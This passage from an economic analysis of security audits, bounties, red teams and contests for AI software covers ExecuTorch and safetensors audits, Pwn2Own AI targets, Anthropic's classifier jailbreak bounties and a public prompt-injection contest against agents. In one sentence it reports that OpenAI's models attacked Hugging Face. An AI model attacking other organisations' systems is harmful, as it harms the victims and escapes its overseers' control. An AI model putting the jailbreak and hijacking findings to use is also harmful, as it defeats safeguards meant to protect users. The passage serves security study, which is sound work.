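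One high-severity finding was that ExecuTorch's developer tools opened pickle files without restrictions, the same type of flaw as the one in Accelerate. ExecuTorch's developers fixed it, but they only partly fixed another high-severity flaw, in an old feature that could corrupt memory. By April they had turned that feature off in the open-source version but still used it internally.

The consultants left much of ExecuTorch unexamined in their nine person-weeks. They did not review the layers that connect it to Android and iOS, although phones are among its main uses. They did not look in depth at its support for chips from several makers, including Qualcomm and Samsung, and they gave less attention to the Python software that prepares the model files. Cygan and colleagues wrote that they were "convinced that additional high-severity issues remain undiscovered" and advised developers not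 to load models from untrusted sources. OSTIF also said the project would benefit from a complete review of its components.

### Paid to read dull code

A hunter who thinks a tidy piece of code has a 1% chance of containing a flaw would expect to lose $79 by searching it, given the other values from the earlier example. An auditor whose contract covers that code earns the same fee for reading it as for reading anything else.

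An auditor can also report which parts of the code look sound, which a developer needs to know when deciding where to spend next month's security budget. Dahlgren and colleagues rated safetensors "strong" on memory safety and error handling, and wrote tests to confirm that saving a model and loading it again gives back the same data. A bounty would not have paid for these ratings or tests.

The fixed fee also pays for advice on what causes the flaws. Besides reporting individual overflows in ExecuTorch, the consultants recommended checking all data as soon as the program reads it from a file. The developers built a new layer for this, which may stop some flaws that nobody has found yet. A bounty hunter paid per report would have had little reason to suggest it, since it would leave fewer flaws to report.

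### Effort the client cannot see

The weakness of the fixed fee is that the client pays for effort but mostly sees only the report. Let F be the fee, e the person-weeks of careful work that the firm really does, and c(e) the cost of that work, which rises with e. The firm's profit is

F − c(e)

Since the fee is fixed, the firm makes the most money by doing the least work that the client will accept. Suppose the fee is $100,000 for ten person-weeks, and each person-week of careful work costs the firm $7,000. The firm makes $30,000 if it does all ten weeks, but $58,000 if it does six and fills the rest with automated scans.

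Automated scans can make a thin audit look thorough. In the ExecuTorch audit, the existing Semgrep rules found nothing, and the useful rules were those the consultants wrote after studying the code. When the same firm reviewed YOLOv7, a program that recognises objects in images, its existing rules for machine learning code found one of the 12 security issues, according to Trail of Bits' *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model* (2023). A lazy auditor could have run the same tools, and a client would struggle to tell from a list of them that anything was missing.

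Clients have several ways to make skimping less attractive. With these included, the firm's expected profit becomes

F + b·n(e) − c(e) − s(e)·L

Here b is a bonus for each confirmed flaw, n(e) is the number of confirmed flaws, s(e) is the chance that someone exposes careless work, and L is the future profit the firm would then lose.

Reputation affects the firm's choice through L, the future profit it would lose if exposed. By skipping four weeks, the firm in the example saves $28,000. If that raises the chance of exposure by ten percentage points, doing the work is more profitable only if L is more than $280,000. An established firm may well have that much to lose, but a small firm that expects to close or be sold may not. Exposure is also uncertain. Careful auditors miss flaws too, so when an attacker later finds one in audited code, the client may not be able to tell whether the firm skimped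 or was unlucky.

If the contract names the staff, the firm can't promise its best people and then send trainees. Naming them also puts the consultants' own reputations at risk. Fredrik Dahlgren worked on both the safetensors and the ExecuTorch audits, so a client in 2026 could have read his earlier work before agreeing to the team. However, a list of names doesn't show how many hours each person worked.

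Coverage records list what the auditors read, ran and left out, so the client can see part of the auditors' effort. They are most useful when the client can repeat the work. Cygan and colleagues included their fuzz test and new Semgrep rules in the report, so ExecuTorch's developers can run both on later versions. But a record can show that a consultant opened a file without showing how carefully they read it. A client that judges auditors by the length of the list may get a shallow look at everything.

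A bonus per confirmed flaw rewards effort directly. If another week of work costs $7,000 and turns up two flaws on average, any bonus above $3,500 makes that week profitable. In tidy code, where a week might have a one-in-ten chance of turning up a flaw, the bonus would have to exceed $70,000. So a bonus draws auditors towards messy code, as a bounty draws hunters, which weakens the main advantage of a fixed fee. It also gives auditors a reason to count one mistake several times. Cygan and colleagues reported a group of related overflows in ExecuTorch's graphics code as a single finding, which a firm paid per finding might have split up.

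For most audits, naming the staff and keeping a record detailed enough to repeat the work seem a better first step than offering a large bonus. These measures cost the client little and still let the auditor report that a part looks sound.

### Do clients choose lenient auditors?

The client usually picks the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to publish the report. A company that wants a certificate to show its customers therefore has a reason to hire a firm that finds little, and the firm has a reason to oblige if it hopes for more work.

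The relationships that would make this possible exist. Hugging Face took part in the safetensors audit and later hired Trail of Bits to review Gradio, its tool for building web pages around models. Trail of Bits (2025) used Hugging Face's praise for the Gradio review in its marketing. Trail of Bits' *SafeTensors* (2023), an entry in the firm's online list of its work, links to September 2026 audits for OpenAI and Google. Trail of Bits therefore has a lot of future business with AI companies to protect.

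But what future clients want also matters. Hugging Face praised the Gradio team for finding many security issues that required a deep understanding of the software. A developer that will have to deal with any later break-in has good reason to want a strict auditor. The danger of leniency is greatest when the developer wants the report mainly for show and someone else would suffer from the missed flaws.

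The published results don't settle whether auditors go easy on their clients. Trail of Bits found no high-severity flaws in a two-week audit of safetensors, whose backers wanted to promote the format. The firm's *YOLOv7* (2023), which names no client, reports five in four weeks. Leniency toward clients could explain the difference, but the software explains it at least as well. Safetensors is a small library written mostly in Rust, which prevents many memory errors, while YOLOv7 loaded pickle files throughout its code. The ExecuTorch report is also hard to call lenient, since it warned against using the software on untrusted files.

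A third party can make an auditor less dependent on the developer by hiring the auditor itself. OSTIF, rather than ExecuTorch's developers, hired Trail of Bits. In *Potential collaboration on a security audit of vLLM*, Derek, who introduced himself as OSTIF's founder, also offered a free security review to the makers of vLLM, the inference server that Olmo's team used. If an outside fund pays, the maintainers can't use the fee to reward a lenient auditor. But they can still refuse the audit, so the fund has some reason not to seem hostile.

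When the developer does pay, it could promise in advance to publish the report, which would stop it from burying bad results. A second firm could also recheck a random sample of audits. If it rechecked one in five and noticed skimped work half the time, rechecking would create the 10% chance of exposure in the earlier example. Rechecking costs money, but it would let honest firms prove that they are worth their fees.

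### How much does a clean report prove?

Suppose that half of 100 pieces of software have a severe flaw. An auditor who catches 70% of such flaws would report 35 of the 50 and give the other 65 pieces a clean report. Fifteen of those 65 (23%) would still have a severe flaw. If the auditor had skimped and caught only 20%, 40 of the 90 clean reports (44%) would be wrong.

A clean report from a careful auditor cuts the estimated chance of a severe flaw by more than half, while one from a careless auditor barely changes it. The two reports may look much the same to a reader, so it matters how much effort the auditor put in and how much of the system they covered. A bounty that brings in no reports is even harder to interpret, because the developer may not know whether anyone looked.

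Earlier testing can prove little about whether code is secure. ExecuTorch already had a large set of tests and its own fuzzing, yet the consultants found many severe flaws with what they called a relatively simple fuzz test. Even a careful report covers only one version of the code, and the version of ExecuTorch they reviewed was already several months old when the final report came out.

A report also doesn't cover software outside its scope, although clients may be tempted to claim more than it supports. After the 2023 review, EleutherAI published a post called *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. The audit supported choosing safetensors over pickle, and Hugging Face had fixed most of the problems it found. But Dahlgren and colleagues had rated the library "weak" on arithmetic, data handling and documentation, and they warned against treating their findings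 as a complete list.

They also didn't review all the programs that people use to share and load models. Digregorio et al. (2025) found six previously unknown flaws in such programs and in model-sharing sites, each of which could let an attacker run code. Loading a model can be unsafe even if its file format stores data rather than instructions, as JSON does, because the program that rebuilds the model from the file may have a flaw. Some developers had assumed that such formats must be safe.

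The objection therefore applies to broad claims of safety. A narrow claim, such as "these tests found no memory errors in this version of the loader", can still be useful, particularly if other people can rerun the tests.

### OpenAI, Cathedral and Hacktron

In November 2026, OpenAI raised its bounties and announced work with Cathedral and Hacktron, two young security firms that had each recently broken into an AI company.

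According to Hacktron's staff page, its researchers reached OpenAI's internal code through employees' ChatGPT and Codex accounts. Headlines on its media page give the reward as $6,500. Cathedral entered some of Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems through flaws in other companies' business software. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's human researchers had failed for several days before its AI agents got in within 12 hours. Anthropic said that Cathedral had not reached its source code or model weights, and accused the firm of breaking the bounty's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. The episode is good evidence of Cathedral's skill, but a client might reasonably want strict logging of the firm's work.

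Hacktron will work with OpenAI's engineers and start by testing connections to third-party services, according to Hacktron's chief executive, Zhang, in *Partnering with OpenAI*. Zhang does not say whether the companies that run those services have agreed to the tests. Cathedral's researchers will work beside OpenAI's staff during OpenAI's next internal security sprint, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Partners With Cathedral to Boost AI-Powered Cyber Defences*. KultureGeek's *OpenAI s'allie à d'anciens cyber-agents du DOGE pour renforcer sa sécurité* adds that the researchers will search both infrastructure and products.

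Both firms will use OpenAI's own models for the search. Hacktron gets broader access through Daybreak Red, which OpenAI reserves for closely controlled work such as red teaming. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026) explains the usual arrangement, in which OpenAI supplies the model to a security firm and the firm tests a separate customer's systems within limits agreed with that customer. The customer never gets the model. In Hacktron's case, OpenAI is both the supplier and the customer. Better models should make searching cheaper, but they also give OpenAI more leverage over Hacktron, since it could withdraw the model as well as future work.

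The firms have access to a powerful model, but neither Zhang nor the two press reports say whether they may also read OpenAI's private training code. None of these sources gives the fee, the number of person-weeks, a full list of systems or the results. It is also unclear whether OpenAI pays a fixed fee. It might pay a bonus for each flaw, or the firms might accept less money in return for publicity and better tools. For now, these are best described as security engagements with privileged model access, and outsiders can't judge how thorough they are.

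OpenAI has published results from an outside security team before. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The center's experts first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but after combining them with a hijacking attack on the agent, they could take over a user's session about half the time. The center worked under a voluntary agreement, so the case is weak evidence about paid firms, but it shows that OpenAI can discuss flaws in its products publicly. OpenAI could do the same for Cathedral and Hacktron by publishing the person-weeks, the systems they tested and the number of findings at each severity, without giving attackers instructions.

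## Red teams and prize contests

Unlike an audit firm, which agrees to examine certain code, a red team agrees to pursue a goal, such as copying a model's weights without the security staff noticing, and can take any route the contract allows. A prize contest may set the same goal but pays only for results, whereas a hired team earns its fee whether or not it succeeds.

A hired team can skimp on work just as an audit firm can, but its client at least learns whether the team reached the goal and can pay a bonus for reaching it. If the bonus is $20,000 and another week of work costs the team $7,000, the week is profitable only if it raises the chance of success by more than 35 percentage points. Once the team has succeeded, more work earns no further bonus.

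### One complete route

Stealing a model's weights might take three steps: taking over an employee's account, moving from there to the training cluster, and reading the checkpoint. A red team that has managed the first two gains most by working on the third, because a second way into the account wouldn't bring it closer to the goal. If there are four ways into the account, the team may report only one, and a developer who closes that one leaves three open. Fixing a later step that every route shares would be safer.

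A red team gives the client a shorter list of flaws than an audit does, but it proves that those flaws can be combined in an attack. The weaknesses in Triton looked minor individually, so an audit might have put them near the bottom of its report. A red team can also test whether anyone notices an attack, which nobody can learn from reading code.

Contests also favour finding a single route of attack. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in May 2026, four teams attacked Megatron Bridge, NVIDIA's tool for converting models between formats. The teams said they had found many exploits (working attacks), although one was enough to win, according to Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026). The number of winning entries can therefore understate how many exploits the entrants found.

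A developer can get a rough idea of how many routes remain by hiring two teams that don't talk to each other. If there are r equally easy routes, the teams will find the same one with probability 1/r. If they find different ones, there may well be more.

### How much entrants spend

Economists often model a contest as a lottery in which effort buys the tickets. Here V stands for the prize and n for the number of equally skilled entrants, and each entrant's chance of winning equals their share of everyone's spending. An entrant who spends x while each of the others spends y expects to gain

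Vx / (x + (n − 1)y) − x

The best x is the point where one more dollar of spending adds exactly one dollar to expected winnings:

V(n − 1)y / (x + (n − 1)y)² = 1

Since the entrants are alike, they all choose the same amount. Setting y equal to x gives spending of (n − 1)V/n² per entrant and (n − 1)V/n in total. With ten entrants and a $100,000 prize, each spends $9,000, for a total of $90,000.

In theory this is better value than the audit in the earlier example, where a $100,000 fee bought at most $70,000 of careful work. But ten people who search separately may all look in the same place. Orange Tsai, who led the winning team at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, said it is easy to end up with the same bugs as other teams when every hunter uses AI tools (*Why AI Still Needs the Hacker's Mind*, a 2026 press release from his firm, DEVCORE).

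Real entrants also differ in skill. Two equally skilled entrants would each spend $25,000. If one could search twice as much per dollar, each would spend about $22,200, because the weaker entrant would be less likely to win and the stronger one would face less competition. DEVCORE won $505,000 at Berlin in 2026, or 39% of the prize money, and some hunters may stay away from a contest they expect such a team to win.

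The model also assumes that somebody always wins. If there is a 50% chance that anyone can break the target, the prize is worth $50,000 on average and each of the ten entrants spends $4,500. Even when someone wins, the other nine lose their money, so people who can't afford the loss will spend less or stay out. Publicity and the pleasure of the work have the opposite effect.

More entrants add little to total spending. A hundred entrants would spend $99,000 together but only $990 each, less than the $1,000 GPU rental in the earlier example. An open contest therefore suits a target that anyone can test on a laptop. For a training cluster, it is better to invite a few entrants or provide free access to the machines.

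### Rank, first success or a shared pot

A rank prize pays the entrants who do best, regardless of how good their results are. Someone far ahead or hopelessly behind has little reason to continue. A first-success prize pays whoever reaches the goal first. It encourages speed, but it pays nothing for a second route, and a hunter who finishes a day late may go unpaid for months of work.

A shared pot comes closest to paying for a full list of flaws. If 20 equally serious reports share $100,000, each earns $5,000, and a hunter who found ten of them takes half the pot. This gives hunters a reason to keep searching, but also to split one find into several reports. A hunter who passed off one of the 20 reports as two would collect $9,524 instead of $5,000. If nobody finds anything serious, one trivial report could take the whole pot unless the organiser ties payments to severity.

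A first-success prize seems best for a question such as "can anyone reach the weights?", while a shared pot makes more sense for a large amount of new code that nobody has examined.

### Pwn2Own's AI targets

The Zero Day Initiative runs Pwn2Own, where entrants prepare an attack in advance and have a limited time to demonstrate it live. AI infrastructure became a category at the Berlin event in May 2025. To win, entrants had to run their own code on the target, and prompt injection alone was not enough, according to *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin and Introducing an AI Category* (Childs, 2025). The six targets were Triton; the database programs Chroma, Redis and pgvector; Ollama, which runs models on the user's own machine; and NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives isolated programs access to GPUs. In 2026 the organisers offered 13 AI targets, including coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and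 Anthropic's Claude Code.

The daily results that Childs (2025), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*, and Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, posted during the two events give these totals for the AI targets:

| | May 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI targets offered | 6 | 13 |
| AI targets that anyone attacked | 4 | 10 |
| Attacks that failed on stage | 2 | 3 |
| Attacks that earned money | 8 | 23 |
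| Paid attacks classed as duplicates | 4 | 7 |
| Prize money for AI targets | $180,000 | About $496,000 |
| Prize money for the whole event | $1,078,750 | $1,298,250 |

Seven of the 28 new flaws found at a Pwn2Own contest in 2025 were in the AI category. Another Pwn2Own, in Ireland in October 2026, also included AI infrastructure and coding agents. It paid $1,262,000 for 98 flaws across all categories, according to Heute's *Hacker knacken Handys und kassieren 1,2 Millionen*.

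Contestants have to make their attacks work on stage, so they do most of the filtering themselves. Many of the 2026 teams used AI coding agents to look for bugs, and they told Trend Micro that a large share of the agents' findings were false. The teams discarded these at their own expense, whereas at curl a maintainer would have had to check them.

The organisers still have to set up each target and watch each attack, and in 2026 the Berlin event had more would-be entrants than it could take. For the October event, the Zero Day Initiative capped entries at 80 and, apart from up to ten newcomers, admitted only people it had already paid at least $15,000 (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*). Like any reputation threshold, this saves time but favours people who are already established.

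Luck also matters, because only the first successful attack on a target earns the full prize and a random draw decides who goes first. In 2026, the first team to break the Container Toolkit won $50,000 and the second won $25,000.

The rules can also exclude well-known weaknesses. NVIDIA sponsored the 2026 event and brought its own category of products, TrendAI (2026) reports. Childs (2026) writes in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* that the rules for Megatron Bridge excluded attacks that relied on pickle files. This exclusion pushed hunters towards less familiar problems.

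### Saving a flaw for the event

A hunter who finds a flaw in February has to decide whether to report it at once or keep it for the contest in May. Suppose a bounty pays $10,000 today and the contest pays $40,000 in three months. Another report or a routine update could make the flaw worthless before then, but waiting still has the higher expected payout unless the chance of that is above 37% a month. Users stay exposed while the hunter waits, and the vendor has another 90 days after the contest to publish a fix.

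Some hunters evidently hold back their finds until a contest. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* (2026) describes people who had finished attacks ready when the organisers turned them away. One group had 86 flaws, in software that included PyTorch and NVIDIA products. Many then went to the vendors or published their finds. This threatened the accepted contestants, because a last-minute fix could stop their attacks from working.

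Trend Micro considers Ollama a poor contest target because it is updated so often that a bug hunter can spend weeks on an attack and then find that it fails on the newest version.

Pwn2Own pays for duplicates at a reduced rate. In 2025, four of the five working attacks on Triton used a flaw that NVIDIA knew about but had not yet patched, and Childs lists $15,000 for each, half the full prize. In 2026, all four working attacks on Anthropic's coding agent counted as duplicates and earned $70,000 in total. The payments are fair to people who did the work honestly, but they also make it less risky to delay reporting a flaw.

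Duplicates still have some value to the vendor. When four teams bring flaws that NVIDIA knows about but hasn't patched, attackers can probably find them too, so patching becomes more urgent. A high duplicate rate might also mean that the easy flaws are running out, though it could be high because hunters all use similar tools.

An organiser could pay the contest price for any qualifying flaw reported early, which would remove most of researchers' reason to hold flaws back until the contest. But this would leave fewer flaws to demonstrate on stage.

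### Anthropic's tests of its classifiers

Anthropic pays invited bug hunters to attack its safety classifiers, which screen a model's conversations for dangerous material. In the summer of 2024, it offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a safety system it had not yet released, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden questions.

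Anthropic (2025) raised the maximum bounty to $25,000 for a second test, which covered updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That test ended on 18 May 2025, and the participants then began testing the classifiers for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes a permanent version that pays up to $35,000 and focuses on biological threats.

These programmes combine a bounty's payment rule with a red team's goal. Accepted hunters receive a set of harmful questions, and Anthropic pays more for more detailed and accurate answers from the model. A fixed list of questions makes reports easier to compare. Because only universal jailbreaks qualify, Anthropic also doesn't have to pay separately for every new wording that defeats the filter once. However, a narrow jailbreak earns nothing, even though it could be enough for someone who wants the answer to a single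 dangerous question.

The hunter bears the risk of working without being paid. For a hunter whose time is worth $75 an hour, 200 hours of work costs $15,000. That equals the maximum reward in 2024, so the hunter had to be certain of success to break even. With a $35,000 reward, a 43% chance is enough. Anthropic reduces hunters' other costs by giving them free access to a model with its latest classifiers.

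None of the three announcements includes the number of entrants or successful jailbreaks, or the amount paid, so readers can't tell from them whether the top reward rose because the classifiers had become harder to beat. Hunters can't supply the missing information, because they sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even resolved flaws.

### A public contest for breaking agents

For four weeks in March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a contest open to the public. Entrants tried to make AI agents in simulated workplaces break their own rules, for example by disclosing private data. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports the results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week follow-up limited to planted instructions.

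| | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Entrants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |

Both prize pools come to about $86 per entrant. The first contest paid for the total number of successes, for speed and for being first to break a model, but few entrants can have expected a decent hourly wage. Access to the models was free and anyone could start at once, whereas an attack on Triton takes preparation.

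Entrants broke every model in the first contest. In the second, 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. These rates don't predict how often real attacks succeed, because entrants could see the conversation and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for. A few skilled people also strongly influenced the results.

Successes in the second contest grew roughly in proportion to attempts until the end. In bounty programmes, discoveries usually slow within weeks as hunters use up the easy flaws. The agent contest may have ended too early to show this slowdown, or its counting method may have hidden it. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario, but counted reworded copies as new. Some templates worked in as many as 21 of the 41 scenarios. The 8,648 successes therefore represent far fewer separate weaknesses, and developers can't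 treat the total as the number of flaws to fix.

Gray Swan has since repeated the contest several times. It then began a three-week bounty on agents in commercial use, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam's developer is one of the sponsors.

### Software as the judge

Contests of this size need automatic judging. Entrants in the follow-up submitted 67,634 attacks for judging. Paying people $75 an hour to spend five minutes on each would have cost about $423,000, more than ten times the prize pool.

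In most scenarios the organisers used two automatic judges. A program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, such as sending a particular command to a tool. A language model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on points such as whether it hid the attack from the user, and every score had to be above 7. The program's check leaves little room for judgement, but the language model's verdict depends on that threshold, which the organisers carried over from earlier contests and did not tune on the new data. In the 2025 contest, entrants could appeal automatic verdicts to human experts.

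Huntr uses this kind of judging in the challenges that replaced its programme for open-source code. Hunters attack a simulated agent, such as a stock brokerage assistant or a medical triage bot. According to Huntr's *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI*, software detects at once whether an attack has achieved the objective, and hunters don't write a report. Each success goes on a leaderboard, and a hunter's final place determines the cash prize.

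This removes most of the problems that wore out curl's maintainers. A false claim wastes only a moment of computer time, nobody argues about severity, and hunters don't wait months for an answer. Huntr controls the simulated agents, so it no longer sends unpaid work to volunteers. The sealed environment also keeps attacks from reaching real companies, which some tests of AI agents have failed to prevent.

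By the break-even rule, if an automatic check costs five cents and a successful attack is worth $5 to the organiser, only 1% of submitted attacks need to succeed. In the follow-up contest, 12.8% of the attacks that entrants submitted for judging succeeded.

But scoring software can detect only the kinds of success it was programmed to check for, so a hunter who finds an unexpected flaw in the simulated agent may be unable to score with it. Nobody could win a challenge with the Triton chain unless the organisers had included a Triton server and a test for whether a hunter had read its memory. Hunters may also score without doing anything harmful, by exploiting a flaw in the test itself.

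It also matters when a leaderboard contest doesn't require a written report. A successful prompt shows that an attack works, but the developer still has to find out why, and the hunter has no reason to help. Pwn2Own requires a written explanation with every exploit. A leaderboard contest could require one from the top few entrants, which would be little extra work for the organiser because there would be only a handful of reports to read.

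### When nobody wins

An unclaimed prize might mean that the target is secure. It might also mean that few people tried, that the prize was too small, or that an attack that could have won failed on the day of the contest.

On 15 May 2025, a team from Wiz ran out of time to complete its attack on Triton at Pwn2Own. The same day, Wiz reported to NVIDIA the chain of Triton flaws it had found. Whether or not the two attacks were the same, the failed attempt at the contest was weak evidence that Triton was safe.

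The only attempt to break into Oracle's Autonomous AI Database in Berlin in May 2026 failed. Before the event, Hackread reported that the security firm FuzzingLabs already had a way in and would disclose it outside the contest. In October, a team combined five flaws to break into the database on stage, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One* (2026).

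Even a large prize can go unclaimed for reasons outsiders can't see. The Zero Day Initiative offered $1 million for an attack on WhatsApp in October 2025. The only publicly reported team withdrew before its demonstration but shared its research privately with the organisers and Meta, WhatsApp's owner (Trend Micro, 2025). Nobody won the prize, but Meta may still have learned about flaws it could fix.

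Contests provide the weakest evidence about targets that nobody attacks. Ollama had no attempts in 2025, and a team broke it a year later. Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for serving models across many GPUs, had none in 2026. Hunters may have looked at it and found nothing, or they may have skipped it because it is harder to set up at home than most of the other targets. Organisers could help readers tell these cases apart by publishing how many people registered for each target, how many withdrew and roughly how long they had worked on it.

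## How internal reviewers' incentives differ from hunters'

Internal reviewers are employees who check their organisation's own code or systems. They earn their salary whatever they find, so internal review ought to cover the places where hunters expect no reward. But reviewers also have managers, colleagues and often other work to finish, which affect what they examine and which suspicions they mention.

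| | Hunter | Internal reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Only for confirmed reports | Salary, with promotion at a manager's discretion |
| Access | What customers or the public can reach | Private code, logs and test machines |
| Knowledge | Often experience of many companies' systems | How this system should work, and who wrote it |
| Choice of target | Anything in scope | Mostly what a manager assigns |
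| Deadline | None, though a rival may report first | The release date |
| Credit | Often a public acknowledgement | Seldom visible outside the company |
| Cost of a false alarm | The time spent on it | The time, and perhaps a colleague's delayed release |

### The cost of raising an alarm

A hunter can profit from reporting even a weak suspicion. If writing it up takes an hour of the hunter's time, worth $75, and the reward is $5,000, the hunter gains on average whenever the chance of payment is above 1.5%.

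An employee has more to lose from a false alarm than a hunter does. Suppose an employee who holds up a release over a false alarm loses three times as much goodwill and standing as a real find would earn. The employee then has reason to speak up only when at least 75% sure. If catching a real flaw in time saves the company $40,000 and a needless delay costs it $10,000, the company benefits from any warning with more than a 20% chance of being right. The employee therefore has reason to withhold suspicions that are between 20% and 75% likely to be right, even though the company would gain from hearing them.

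A company can narrow that range by letting staff report a doubt without automatically stopping the release, and by not holding honest mistakes against them. It also has to act on some of the warnings. Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move quickly so the models could come out on time, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report. OpenAI replied that it takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them.

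The case can't show how often executives misjudge warnings, because the employees were anonymous and newspapers rarely cover warnings that turned out to be wrong. But the complaint wasn't isolated, since Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), a Reuters story, traces internal worries about security back to before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

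### When a manager can measure only part of the job

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed how an employee divides time between several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. The employee shifts time to whichever task brings the most pay and satisfaction, so a bonus for a measured task draws time away from the others. An employer who needs all the tasks done may therefore do better with a small bonus, or none.

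Suppose an engineer has 40 hours a week to divide between building features and reviewing code. Feature work gives the engineer satisfaction worth $15 an hour. Review is interesting at first and then gets dull, so hour number r of it is worth 60 − 3r dollars. On a flat salary, the engineer reviews until

60 − 3r = 15

which happens after 15 hours. A bonus worth $30 for each hour of feature work raises the right-hand side to 45, and review falls to five hours. If the bonus reaches $45, the engineer stops reviewing altogether. The company sees more features and may not notice what it has lost, because managers can count shipped features but not the break-ins that careful review prevented.

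A promotion that depends on shipped features works the same way as a cash bonus, and so might a researcher's wish to publish first. Mediafax reported in *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026) that, according to Reuters' sources, OpenAI's researchers often changed internal testing tools without a rigorous security check of every change. Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts this behavior in people whose managers judge them on research results, although Mediafax doesn't report how OpenAI judged its researchers. OpenAI says it regularly checks the security of its internal tools.

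### Paying employees for each bug

Paying staff for every flaw they report would measure security work too, but employees can also create flaws. In the hunter's formula, p(1 − d)vR − c, an engineer who plants a flaw is certain to find it (p = 1), faces almost no competition and has a search cost of nearly zero. With a $5,000 reward and the earlier 60% chance of acceptance, the planted flaw would earn about $3,000 on average, compared with the honest hunter's $5 per search.

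Fear of dismissal should prevent most of this. If losing the job would cost the engineer $150,000, a 2% chance of exposure cancels the gain. Carelessness is harder to punish. An engineer could write code hastily and later collect the reward for fixing it, and nobody could prove the sloppiness was deliberate. Barring people from claiming rewards on their own code helps, unless two colleagues agree to report each other's mistakes. Ordinary bounties carry a little of this risk too, because an employee might pass a flaw to a friend outside who claims the public bounty.

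Trivial reports are probably the more common problem. Someone with access to all of a company's code can find hundreds of small imperfections with a scanning tool, and checking them takes reviewers away from serious flaws. Paying per bug also discourages employees from helping one another, because a reviewer who teaches colleagues to avoid a type of mistake gives up the rewards for finding it later.

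An occasional award after an especially good find seems safer, since nobody can plan their week around it.

### Security teams with their own managers

Holmström and Milgrom also suggested putting hard-to-measure work in a separate job. Many companies do something like this with a salaried security team whose manager isn't responsible for shipping features. Reviewers on that team have no feature bonus to draw them away from reviews, and they can delay a release without upsetting their own boss.

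Using a separate team removes this conflict for the reviewer, but somebody senior still has to choose between the warning and the release date. At OpenAI, employees' security concerns reached both the executives and the board, according to Reuters' sources, and problems persisted. A separate team also knows the code less well than the people who wrote it. It needs a way to measure its own success too, and the number of flaws found is a tempting but poor measure.

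OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction on a related question, whether a model is too dangerous to release. A named team used to make that judgement. Senior people inside the product teams now make it, and OpenAI hasn't said who they are, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. OpenAI still slowed down in August 2026, according to the article, so the old team was evidently not the only thing that could stop a release. But the people who now decide also have products to ship, and separate management is meant to avoid that conflict.

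### Internal and external finds in two browsers

The most detailed comparison of what insiders and outsiders find is a study of web browsers, *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023). It draws on security reports for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, from 2008 to 2022, and for Mozilla's Firefox from 2012 to 2022.

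The researchers separated internal from external Chromium reports by the reporter's email address and looked into unclear cases by hand. For Firefox, they started with the labels that mark outside reports, then read the comments and found about 650 more outside reports that had seemed to come from Mozilla's staff. Relying on the labels alone might have put the outsiders' share at about 20% instead of 30%. The researchers also checked about 50 people who appeared to belong to both groups, and matched names against Mozilla's public advisories. They could classify 97% of the Firefox reports.

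| | Chromium | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reports | 25,358 | 6,066 |
| Share from outsiders | 48% | 30% |
| Outsiders' reports that affected stable releases | 78.9% | 57.8% |
| Insiders' reports that affected stable releases | 50.1% | 45.9% |
| Outsiders' most common flaw | Using memory after the program has released it | Reading or writing outside a block of memory |
| Insiders' most common flaw | Reading or writing outside a block of memory | Reading or writing outside a block of memory |

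Outsiders concentrated on stable releases, which the public uses, rather than development releases, which go mostly to testers. They also reported more of the critical flaws than insiders did. In Firefox, outsiders' reports most often concerned the code that handles the structure of web pages, while insiders' reports most often concerned the JavaScript compiler.

The two groups differed significantly in severity, type of flaw, part of the browser, programming language and release. With thousands of reports, even small differences are statistically significant, but the 29-point gap in Chromium's stable releases is large. Some of the differences may be between people and machines, because the internal reports include flaws that automated tools found. The reward rules could explain others. Both browsers' bounty programs paid mostly by severity, which gave hunters a reason to look for critical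 flaws, but neither seems to have paid more for flaws in stable releases.

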